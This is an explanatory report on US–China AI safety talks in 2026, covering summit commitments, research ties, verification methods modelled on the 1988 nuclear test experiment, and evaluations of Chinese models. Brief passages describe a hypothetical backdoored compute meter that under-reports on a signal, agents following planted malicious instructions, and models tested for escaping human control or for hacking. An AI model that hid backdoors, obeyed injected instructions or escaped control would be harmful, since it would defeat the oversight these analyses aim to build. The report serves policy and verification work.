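Six days is very little time to design an alert system, and the officials do not seem to have done so. A week later, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the system as something Washington was going to propose. On November 10, Bessent said in a New York speech that the two sides had agreed to establish a direct channel for serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation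 and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be the most technical cooperation either government has publicly proposed to the other. In the same speech, he warned that "our interests will not always coincide".

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also opposed global rules that might hold AI back. Xi called for the two countries to address security risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

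It is unclear whether the governments held the separate exchange scheduled for November as part of the dialogue. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so they may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange. If specialists did meet to compare ways of testing models, the result has received much less publicity than the presidents' remarks.

### What the governments wrote and what officials said

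The White House and China's State Council each published three sentences on AI after the September summit. ChinaTechNews quotes both versions, which are nearly identical. These are the differences:

| Subject | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| What it will discuss | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
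| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | "for SI incidents" | "for AI incidents" |

The two versions are worded so similarly that the governments probably negotiated a common text and then adjusted it. That makes the commitment somewhat firmer than if each government had described the meeting in its own words. Both versions refer to the "next exchange", so both governments seem to count the September talks as the first. The Chinese date is a little stricter, since a meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording.

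In New York, Bessent proposed alerts about incidents that ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) describes as possible threats to national security. Both published versions refer only to "incidents", without that threshold. The governments may have left the threshold for later or failed to agree on one.

The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). *Urgent* (2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, still called it AI, which is a reason for caution when one government announces what the other has accepted.

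That caution applies to the best-known result of the Shenzhen summit. On November 20, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but his account is the only source for the agreement. Xi's call for human control of AI is similar but does not specify military decisions.

Bessent's own wording also changed during the interview, from "any military decisions" to "major military actions", as quoted in Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Only the first phrase would clearly cover a drone choosing a single target. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

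The table below shows how firm each commitment was in early December 2026.

| Commitment | Date | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | November 2024 | Both governments' written accounts |
| A regular AI dialogue | September 2026 | Both governments' written accounts |
| An AI incident channel | September 2026 | Both governments' written accounts, without terms |
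| Exchange of testing practices | November 10, 2026 | Bessent's speech, as an expectation |
| "Minimum guardrails" | November 19, 2026 | Trump's interview with NBC |
| Human involvement in major military operations | November 20, 2026 | Bessent's interview with CNBC |

Spoken promises can still matter. The White House's fact sheet did not back up Bessent's talk of a safety protocol in May, but four months later the governments put a dialogue and a channel in writing. The exchange of testing practices may also be put in writing. Until then, a future treasury secretary could drop it without breaking any published agreement with China.

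### Are the AI talks insulated from other disputes?

Greer said that the September talks excluded export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them. Stanciuc notes that Beijing has pressed to reopen this issue more consistently than any other. With it left out, the two sides could agree on an incident channel without first settling their hardest dispute. But the exclusion only works while China tolerates it, and in Geneva the Chinese delegation had brought up American restrictions despite being told they were not negotiable.

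The AI talks are much less separate from trade. Trade negotiators held the September meeting, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchange as part of economic and trade consultations. Bessent said in June that he was a key official for AI policy and the overall manager of economic relations with China, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Treasury Chief Predicts Oil Price Drop, Slower Inflation as Hostilities End*. When he proposed the alert system, the tariff truce and China's pause on rare earth controls were both due to expire on November 10. According to ABC News, the governments announced the incident channel together with a two-month extension of the trade truce, and the White House's statement also included Chinese purchases of American coal.

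This arrangement has some advantages. Bessent and He meet often and have direct access to their presidents, so AI gets more attention from senior officials than it did after Geneva. Russia's entry into the space station also followed a separate bargain, over the sale of rocket technology to India, and the partnership later outgrew it. But negotiators who handle tariffs and AI together can easily trade one for the other, and if the trade talks collapse, the AI talks may lose both their meetings and their sponsors.

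Washington tested the arrangement just before the Shenzhen summit. On November 16 it announced further limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, according to BigGo Finance. Trump and Xi still met three days later and discussed AI. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy with a licence. He said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own supply. The new limits may therefore have hurt China less than they would have a few years ago.

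China was also hosting the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies that week and wanted to keep the trade truce, so Xi had strong reasons to hold the meeting even if he cared nothing about AI safety. The summit therefore shows that the wider relationship survived a new chip restriction, but it is weaker evidence about how the AI talks would do without that relationship.

American accusations of theft have not stopped the talks. Before the May summit Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. Around the same time, Washington imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms over satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Bessent still announced the planned safety protocol during the summit.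 Allegations of Chinese spying around Nvidia followed in November. China's foreign ministry called them "groundless", and Bessent said they did not come up when the presidents met in Shenzhen.

These accusations may still affect what the two sides are willing to discuss. An official who believes that China steals American models can attend a meeting about AI risks and reveal almost nothing, and outsiders would not be able to tell that meeting from a successful one. Withholding information would be a bigger obstacle to the planned exchange of testing practices, because officials have to describe a method before anyone can learn from it.

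China is also becoming more protective of its AI. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that China's commerce and science ministries have proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to their export control list. The ministries said the changes would still allow normal international exchanges, but the controls could give Chinese researchers another reason to hesitate before sharing their work.

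None of the disputes of 2026 severely tested the AI talks. Both presidents wanted stability, and Xi said in Shenzhen that relations were improving. They agreed to maintain the trade truce, which is due to expire in January 2027, and Bessent, speaking in New York, described a relationship built on "balance and reciprocity". A collapse of the truce or a military crisis over Taiwan would be a much better test of whether the AI talks are insulated from other disputes than the chip restrictions of November were.

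### Researchers kept working together

American and Chinese scientists worked together on AI safety without waiting for their governments. China became the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers in 2017, according to Bucknall and colleagues, and remained so through Trump's first trade war, the chip restrictions that began in 2022, and the long gap after Geneva.

Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 found that the number of AI papers with both American and Chinese authors roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but grew by only 2.1 percent in 2021, the slowest rate of the period. These figures cover all AI research, of which safety is a small part, but they suggest that tension slowed the growth of joint work without ending it.

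Co-authorship is better protected from political tensions than the government talks, partly because thousands of researchers decide separately whether to work together. If one partnership ends, the others continue, and a government can't stop them all by cancelling one meeting. Most of these researchers also intend to publish their results, so working with a foreign colleague reveals little that a rival couldn't read later. Governments can still discourage collaboration through visas, funding rules or investigations.

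However, some forms of cooperation require governments to act. Two professors can jointly publish a better way to test whether a model deceives people, but they cannot promise that Beijing will warn Washington about an escaped model, or give inspectors access to a company's unreleased model.

### Do the talks make Americans safer?

Jeannette Chu, who oversaw export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, thinks the talks are a matter of "self-preservation" for the United States. She argued at an event in July that American officials learn through dialogue where China is going with AI and what has succeeded or failed there. Chow reports that if they stop talking, they also lose a chance to learn about Chinese weaknesses. Bessent's call for more transparency between the two leading AI powers is a milder version of this argument.

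Chu's argument would hold even if the dialogue never produced an agreement. But it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say little, since she mentioned exploiting those weaknesses as well as understanding them. The Americans learn the most if China speaks openly, but China has less reason to do so if it thinks the Americans are there to gather intelligence.

Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, sees a different benefit. He told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management in September looked like an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". On this view, regular meetings are useful in themselves because officials who already know one another can act faster in an emergency. The two-year gap after Geneva shows how easily those meetings can lapse.

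People who distrust the talks can point to the theft accusations. If Chinese companies are copying American models, officials might only help them by explaining how American laboratories test and protect those models. Skeptics can also cite Bessent, who has called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Anyone who agrees with him will be suspicious of a dialogue that might lead to limits on American companies, especially if Beijing could secretly ignore the same limits. Trump seems to share some of this suspicion, since he endorsed minimum guardrails but rejected strong regulation at the same summit.

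The objection about limits barely applies to the talks so far, because they have imposed none. Chinese officials also have reason for distrust, since the United States asks them to cooperate on AI safety while restricting the chips they need. Bessent's claim that talks are possible because America leads also implies that he might favor them less if China caught up. Still, after the September summit, China's government called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

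Both sides of this argument probably overstate what the present talks can do. Trade negotiators know few technical secrets, so they can neither give much away nor learn much about the other country's models. The potential gains and losses would both grow if specialists began comparing how they test models before release, and would then depend heavily on exactly what they shared.

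## What safety work can be shared without strengthening a rival?

An exchange about AI safety can help a rival build better models, learn military secrets or tamper with shared equipment. In their April 2025 paper, Bucknall and colleagues sorted these risks into four types and rated four kinds of technical work against each. Universities and companies already screen foreign partners, for example by checking names against sanctions lists, but few of these checks cover the technology itself.

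### Four risks and four kinds of work

Joint safety work might advance AI everywhere, including abilities that could do harm, because safety and capability often improve together. A government that wanted a new ability for itself would not want to help spread it. The work might also advance the rival in particular, through the results or through knowledge and equipment the rival gains by taking part. The leading country has the most to lose from this.

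Cooperation might expose secrets about things other than AI. For example, researchers need detailed knowledge of a country's networks to estimate how badly an AI-assisted attack could damage them. Cooperation might also give a rival the chance to hide a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software, or to divert computers meant for safety research to something harmful.

The four kinds of work are verification research, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. "Protocols" are written procedures and standards, and "infrastructure" means the computers and software that safety researchers use. Bucknall and colleagues rated them as follows:

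| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Advances the rival | Exposes secrets | Allows sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

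Protocols carry the least risk because they mostly record what everyone already knows, and nobody needs access to anyone else's AI systems. Verification research also carries little risk because a verifier confirms a claim about a system without improving it, and the partners can choose claims that reveal nothing new. A shared computing cluster is riskier because the same machines could train a dangerous model, although the partners might notice. Evaluations carry more risk mainly because good testers know how to draw out a model's best performance, and because writing a test of weapons knowledge requires having that knowledge.

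These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and they rate evaluations only half a step riskier than verification research on three of the risks and equal to it on sabotage. The low scores also depend on partners avoiding sensitive subjects. Partners could avoid them in evaluations too, for example by testing whether a model produces false or biased content, which Bucknall and colleagues agree would not expose sensitive information. The choice of subject may therefore matter about as much as the choice of research area.

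In terms of the margin model, the ratings cover the leak but not the safety benefit or the political cost.

### How safety work makes models stronger

Capability spillover is a gain in what AI systems can do that comes as a side effect of safety work. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings. They then train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly.

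Developers can use feedback from human raters to train a model to refuse dangerous requests. But the same training makes the model better at following instructions in general, and so more useful to whoever owns it. The training also works with any set of values. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, points out that raters could reward Chinese Communist Party ideology as easily as freedom and equality.

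It is too late to keep China from using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers at Peking University published their own variant, Safe RLHF, in 2023. Users can still trick models trained this way into giving dangerous answers, so RLHF has arguably improved usefulness more dependably than safety.

Spillover can also be less direct. RAND notes that a developer could use a test of a model's hacking ability to train the model to hack. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings, partly to find out whether it is safe, and in a few cases their discoveries have inspired more efficient model designs. These designs are no safer, but they help developers who are short of computing power, including Chinese companies that can't buy the best chips.

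A safety technique could increase the danger even if it adds nothing to a model's abilities. RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which may encourage people to drive faster. Suppose a technique makes each use of an AI system 25 percent less likely to cause an accident. If the owner then uses the system a third more often, the expected number of accidents is unchanged (0.75 × 4/3 = 1). If the owner also uses it for riskier jobs, such as controlling weapons, the danger could grow.

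### Sharing the lock but not the weapon

In the early 1960s, American officials gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, which are locks for nuclear weapons. They later decided against sharing the locks with Pakistan, partly because of a similar worry that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to launch.

Bucknall and colleagues take the Soviet case from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's study *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). Because the early locks were simple, the Americans could explain them without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. A more complicated lock, built into the workings of a particular bomb, would have been harder to explain without describing the bomb.

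Cooperation may have required prior contact between experts as well as shared interest and simple technology. According to RAND, American and Soviet experts already had a history of contact, which helped them cooperate. The United States had less contact with experts in China and Pakistan, which hindered sharing even though other circumstances tended to favour it. RAND therefore wants American and Chinese AI specialists to start meeting before they need anything from each other, even if they only repeat points on which they agree.

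A permissive action link controls who can use a nuclear weapon without making the weapon more powerful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a poor match because it changes the model itself and tends to improve it. The closest matches in AI are probably safeguards outside the model, such as security for the computers that store it.

### Writing standards together

Much of a model's value lies in its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals them can run the model and remove its safeguards. Each company must keep its own defences secret, but Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could agree on general security methods. They could develop encryption for very large files of weights, or a standard way to connect to the tamper-resistant devices that hold encryption keys. They could also study how an outsider might check a company's security without seeing the weights,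 much as nuclear inspectors check that a country is not diverting material to weapons.

As a precedent, countries agree on security requirements for encryption equipment through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and then build their own versions. The danger is that a discussion of good defences turns into a discussion of the weaknesses in existing ones.

Rivals also have conflicting interests in each other's security. Both the United States and China would benefit if terrorists and criminals couldn't steal a dangerous model, but each country's intelligence agencies may prefer the other's computers to stay easy to break into. China's leading open-weight developers would gain less from better security because they publish their weights, though they would gain more if they began keeping their best models private.

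Safety frameworks are a simpler subject. In them, a developer describes how it will look for dangerous abilities, what level of risk it considers unacceptable and what it will do if a model reaches that level. Several Western companies had published theirs by early 2025. In China, 17 companies signed voluntary safety commitments drafted by a think tank under the industry ministry. The two governments could agree on how to judge such plans, or on which abilities should make a company stop and add safeguards.

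Companies already publish much of what is in their safety frameworks, so comparing them would reveal little. But the more useful these documents are, the more sensitive they become. The rule "Models should not help people make biological weapons" reveals nothing sensitive, but it is too vague to test. A precise list of the laboratory steps a model must not help with would be much easier to apply, but it might also reveal to a rival or a terrorist which steps American experts consider the hardest.

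A shared definition of an AI incident has less of this problem. Negotiators could write invented cases, classify them separately and then discuss the ones they disagreed on, so neither side would need to describe a real incident. China also has experience to offer, since all three of its AI regulations in force at the start of 2025 required some form of incident reporting.

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, July 2026) makes a broader case for learning from China's rules. Sheehan studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. China requires companies to register and test models, and experts from industry, universities and government write the technical standards. Regulators have used this system to introduce labelling of AI-generated content and strict rules for companion chatbots. Sheehan doesn't want the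 United States to copy the system, much of which conflicts with American views on free speech. But if each country has something to learn, the exchange is less likely to seem to benefit only the other side.

Standards are more political than most research, because companies and governments may have to follow them. Under World Trade Organization rules, countries are supposed to base their regulations on international standards where these exist. Bucknall and colleagues say Chinese organisations have pushed standards through an international body and then used this rule to justify imposing them on foreign companies in China. The researchers consider such misuse the exception, but a standard rated "minimal" in the sabotage column can still be used to gain a commercial advantage.

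Experts can also cooperate by reviewing published research. The United States and China were among the 30 countries that took part in the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* in May 2024. Such reviews reveal almost no secrets, although governments may press the experts to soften findings they dislike.

### How rivals measured each other's bombs

Verification research requires closer contact than work on standards does. The best-known precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but by 1988 neither had ratified it because they could not agree on how to check compliance.

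American scientists estimated the size of Soviet nuclear tests from seismic waves. The State Department considered these estimates accurate only to within a factor of two, so a 150-kiloton test could look like anything from 75 to 300 kilotons. The Reagan administration wanted to use a method called CORRTEX, which *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (Lamb, 1988) describes in detail. Engineers bury a cable close to the bomb and send electrical pulses down it. As the shock wave spreads, the pulses return from nearer and nearer points, and the change in their travel time shows how fast the wave is moving. Engineers can estimate the bomb's size from this speed because a bigger bomb produces a faster wave.

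The Soviet Union favoured seismic methods, and in April 1987 it suggested experiments at both countries' test sites. Each side would explode one bomb, and the other side's scientists would measure it using both seismic methods and CORRTEX, the American method. The agreement on procedures ran to 105 single-spaced pages. The first explosion took place in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and the second at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, that September. The United States also wanted to promote CORRTEX. In a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988), the White House said it hoped to give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept the method's routine use.

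Technicians from the two countries had been working together in Nevada since April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*, and the governments agreed to exchange the data from both explosions. Each also gave the other seismic records, geological information and estimated yields for five of its own earlier tests.

The United States and the Soviet Union kept their bomb designs secret during the Joint Verification Experiment (JVE), which limited how they could measure the bombs' yields. Scientists can calculate yield from the radioactive material a bomb leaves behind, but negotiators usually rule this method out because the material also contains clues to the design. CORRTEX, which measures yield with a cable buried near the bomb, had a similar weakness. The cable also picks up the explosion's burst of electromagnetic energy, and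 a detailed recording of that burst would show how the bomb worked. American engineers therefore built the CORRTEX recorders not to capture it. A list of the project's records at the National Archives includes an appendix called "JVE Anti-Intrusiveness Measures".

Secrecy also made the experiment less useful. The Soviet Union had first suggested that each country supply the bomb for the other's test site, so that the visitors would know its real yield and could check their instruments against it. Instead, each country exploded its own bomb at home. The visitors therefore had no independent figure for the yield, and the two sides agreed to treat the reading from a cable in the bomb's shaft as correct.

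A short period of close access could make distant monitoring much better. Lamb cites a study that found seismic readings from outside the Soviet Union would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 once scientists had calibrated them for the Soviet test site. The State Department expected about the same accuracy from CORRTEX at that site, but only with American staff and equipment present for every test.

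The two countries then wrote the procedures into a protocol to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), which took effect in December 1990. If a planned test exceeds 50 kilotons, the visiting side may install up to six cables in a hole that the host drills beside the bomb, and the host's staff may watch. If the visitors record the data digitally, they must explain the format and software so that the host can read the data too.

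The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test that October, so the Americans never used these procedures on a Soviet bomb. Participants still valued the contact. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, considered getting to know American physicists the main result, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The experiment is good evidence that rivals can measure something highly secret together. But relations were improving quickly under the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, so it offers little evidence about whether rivals would continue such work during a quarrel.

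### Checking claims about AI

Negotiators might one day want to limit the amount of computing a developer uses to train a model. A rough formula gives the total:

operations = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of top speed achieved × time

Say a company runs 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, at 40 percent of their top speed for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The total is about 3 × 10^25 operations. To confirm this figure, an inspector would have to learn the data centre's size and how efficiently its engineers use it, both of which the company would prefer to keep private.

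A well-chosen claim can reduce what the inspector needs to know. If the company claims only that it stayed below 10^26 operations, the inspector doesn't need to know its efficiency, because these chips could perform only 7.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days even at full speed. To reveal even less, inspectors could use an instrument that displays only "yes" or "no", like the information barrier that American and Russian scientists built for warhead inspections.

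The inspector would still not know whether the company had used more chips somewhere else. CORRTEX had the same limitation, since it could measure an announced test but could not find a secret one. For AI, Bucknall and colleagues suggest adding spot checks on chip shipments.

A claim about training data is harder to check. In one approach, called recomputation, the developer keeps records of the training run, and a verifier repeats part of it and compares the results. But someone has to hold the data and weights during the check. The partners could use confidential computing, which runs the check on computers whose owners can't see the data or weights. Or the developer could supply a zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs.

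| Method | What it checks | What it might give away |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and records kept by chips | How much computing a developer used | Size of the data centre, chip design, security arrangements |
| Recomputation | Whether training happened as described | Data and weights, unless the computers are sealed |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Whether a computation was correct | Very little, but they require a lot of extra computing |
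| Sensors outside the computers | Roughly what the machines are doing | Details of the model, if the readings are too precise |

Sensors that measure traces such as power use resemble the nuclear case most closely. Like the CORRTEX recorders, they would have to be designed to measure only the agreed quantity well.

Interest in such methods is growing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) is a full report on them. On May 17, 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers met in San Francisco to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unlimited access to them. The discussions covered every method in the table except counting chips. The hosts, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, summarise the event in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). The event's page, *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)*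 (2026), also mentions hardware-backed attestation, in which a chip provides evidence of what software it is running.

Bucknall and colleagues wrote that methods for verifying computing use were new and that formal proofs about how a language model will behave were far from adequate. Formal proofs also carry more spillover risk than the other methods, because working on them might reveal properties of a model that its developers didn't know about.

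### Keeping out hidden backdoors

A country that helps design a verification system could secretly add a backdoor that lets it cheat. For example, a meter might report half the true amount of computing whenever it received a certain signal. Bucknall and colleagues recommend developing these systems in the open, with published code and large rewards for anyone who finds a flaw. The cheating country would then have to hide its backdoor from every expert who wanted the reward.

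Encryption shows that this open approach can help, but only if someone acts on what critics find. Cryptographers around the world examined the candidates for the Advanced Encryption Standard in an open competition, and the winner now protects most financial transactions. But intelligence agencies also subverted an encryption standard at ISO. Outside researchers publicly described a possible backdoor in 2007, yet the method kept its official approval for years.

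Publishing code also doesn't prove that a particular machine is running it, and a finished chip is harder to inspect than a program. This will be a problem for any system built into American chips, since Chinese officials would have to trust hardware that their rival designed. The 1988 experiment suggests a solution, because each side measured the explosions with its own equipment and didn't have to trust the other's. Two AI meters, one from each country, could monitor the same computers, and a backdoor in one would show up when their readings differed. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, would also like many teams to build their own designs so that governments have more than one to choose from.

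Software is easier to share safely. Lawfare describes a demonstration by the British AI Security Institute, the American company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. All the participants could inspect a program before it ran on their private data. Human inspectors remember whatever they see, but programmers can write code that keeps and sends only what the task requires. The participants were on friendly terms, so the demonstration tested the technology but not its resistance to a determined rival.

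### How technical should the talks be?

A RAND commentary suggested in January 2025 that it might be safer for the United States to avoid technical matters with China and favored subjects such as risk management, incident reporting and how to run a safety institute. It accepts that Chinese researchers will probably discover most American technical secrets on their own eventually, but argues that even a few months' lead could be important, especially if AI progress speeds up.

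Sheehan calls technical discussions about testing "delicate but doable". He would like the United States and China to share ways of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately escape human control. They would not need a binding agreement, because each would be reducing the risks for its own reasons. Nor would the Americans have to trust Chinese promises. Discussing the details could help them judge whether the Chinese had thought seriously about a danger, though not whether they would act on it.

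He would probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable. But he would reject an offer from China to do more safety work in exchange for looser chip controls, because he thinks a government that acts only to win a concession will do the work half-heartedly.

The two positions are fairly close. If technical exchanges seem too risky, Sheehan would discuss broader approaches to testing instead, which is near where RAND would begin. They disagree mainly about whether officials can tell in advance how much a technique will help a rival. Sheehan's percentages make the choice look easier than it is, because nobody has reliable figures like these for a real technique. The history of interpretability research supports RAND's caution, since work meant to make AI safer made some models cheaper to run.

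Caution about sharing safety work makes most sense for methods that train a model or draw out its abilities. It is less convincing for much of verification research, because measuring a model more accurately doesn't make it more capable. A rule against sharing work on any technical subject would exclude this research along with the riskier kind.

The two countries could try a small AI version of the 1988 experiment. A visiting team would run a training job whose exact size it knew on ordinary computers in the host country, while both sides measured it with their own instruments. The visitors could bring the job themselves, as the Soviet Union had proposed for the bombs, because a small training job need not contain any secrets. They would then know whether the instruments were right, and neither country would have to open a frontier model or a working data centre to the other.

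## Could rivals share evaluations of their models?

An inspector who has confirmed how much computing went into a model still knows little about what it can do until someone tests it. American officials already test Chinese models without asking anyone in China, and Washington now wants the two governments to compare how they check models before release. How safely they could do so depends on which parts of their tests they share.

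### How testers build an evaluation

British and American officials tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026, and NIST, the American standards agency, published the details. The testers chose two tasks to stand in for the threat of someone using the model to break into computers. The first, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University and requires the model to turn 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The model earns credit for each stage it completes, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code. The second task is an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, with 32 steps that must be completed in order and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

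Elicitation means drawing out the best performance a model can give, and a tester who skimps on it can make a dangerous model look safe. The testers gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at the network, each limited to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text). They ran the closed American models with their outer safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do.

Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench. It never managed to run its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

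Models often take different tests, so the American testers also convert scores to a common scale, using a method much like the one exam boards use to compare candidates who took different exams. A lead of *d* points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(*d*/400). If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91 percent chance.

Chance can strongly affect the results of a test with few attempts. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best models succeeded in six and seven. By a standard calculation, one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from below 1 percent to about 44 percent. Two honest testers who each ran ten attempts could therefore report quite different results for the same model.

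The last part is the threshold, the score at which somebody has to act, for example by delaying a release. The Kimi K3 assessment compared models with one another and set no threshold. NIST concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended business networks if someone directed it and gave it access to the network. It also warned that the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Two governments could agree on all the scores and still disagree about whether such a model is too dangerous to publish.

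### A ladder of sharing

Rivals could share any of these parts without sharing the rest. The steps below run roughly from the least revealing to the most.

| What the partners share | What a rival learns | Nearest example so far |
|---|---|---|
| Research on test reliability | How to measure better, but nothing about a particular model | Published lists of good practice |
| Common software for running tests | How the partner organises its testing | British and Singaporean programs that anyone can use |
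| Test sets | Which abilities worry the partner, and a target to train for | ExploitBench |
| Results | How strong a model is and where it is weak | American reports on Chinese models |
| Elicitation methods | How to get more out of its own models | None between the United States and China |
| Joint tests | How the partner's experts work, and what they look for | British and American tests |
| Access to unreleased models | How far ahead the partner is, and how its safeguards fail | The British and American test of o1 |

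Much of the least sensitive material is already public. NIST has published advice on the statistics of evaluations and a draft guide, open for comment until February 2027, to measuring how much a model helps people do something dangerous. Chinese testers can read both. Bucknall and colleagues see little risk in sharing general software for evaluations, because a program that runs tests doesn't have to contain sensitive questions or clever ways of prompting a model.

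A tester who shares elicitation methods, the techniques for getting the best out of a model, is also explaining how to make the model more useful. For example, researchers found some years ago that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks. Bucknall and colleagues point out that this instruction is useful to testers, but developers have also built it into some reasoning models.

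The order is rough, because the subject and the model also matter. A joint test of an old public model could reveal less than a single score from an unreleased one.

### What allies have tried

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In its first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. The tests covered uncontroversial subjects: academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether the model made things up when answering questions about a text. The testers used Britain's Inspect software and Singapore's Project Moonshot, which is unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

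A second exercise, in early 2025, tested safeguards in ten languages, including Mandarin. They tended to be a little weaker outside English. Many testers used another AI model to grade the answers, but its grades differed from those of human reviewers often enough that people still had to check them. In a third exercise that July, participants tested agents and focused on how choices in the test set-up change the results. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, publishes lists of good practices and open questions.

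The exercises were mainly for practice. Allies who trusted one another still needed several rounds to learn how to get comparable results, even on models that anyone could download, so rivals would probably need longer.

The British and American AI safety institutes went further when they tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024. Each ran its own tests and compared findings with the other. In the American tests, o1 solved 45 percent of 40 public hacking challenges, against 35 percent for the best comparison model. The exercise required OpenAI's consent as well as both governments'.

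No Chinese body is known to have taken part in any of these tests. China's nearest equivalent to the Western institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, began work in February 2025. It is a group of existing universities and research organisations, including Tsinghua University and the industry ministry's think tank. Its main job at first was to represent China in discussions abroad, while its members did their own research and testing. The Americans therefore have several possible partners in China, but it is less clear which of them could commit the government to anything. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes a gap in both countries between the companies and universities that understand frontier models and the officials who have the authority to act.

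### American tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, runs the American tests. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The Trump administration has since renamed it again, replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence", but most of its reports carry the older name.

CAISI published its first test of Chinese models in 2025 and reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow planted malicious instructions.

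Later reports have mostly measured how far Chinese models trail American ones. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it was released in November 2025, though still behind the leading American models. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. GLM-5.2, from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), came closer in June. CAISI (2026) found it about level with an American model released six months earlier, and in hacking with one released four months earlier.

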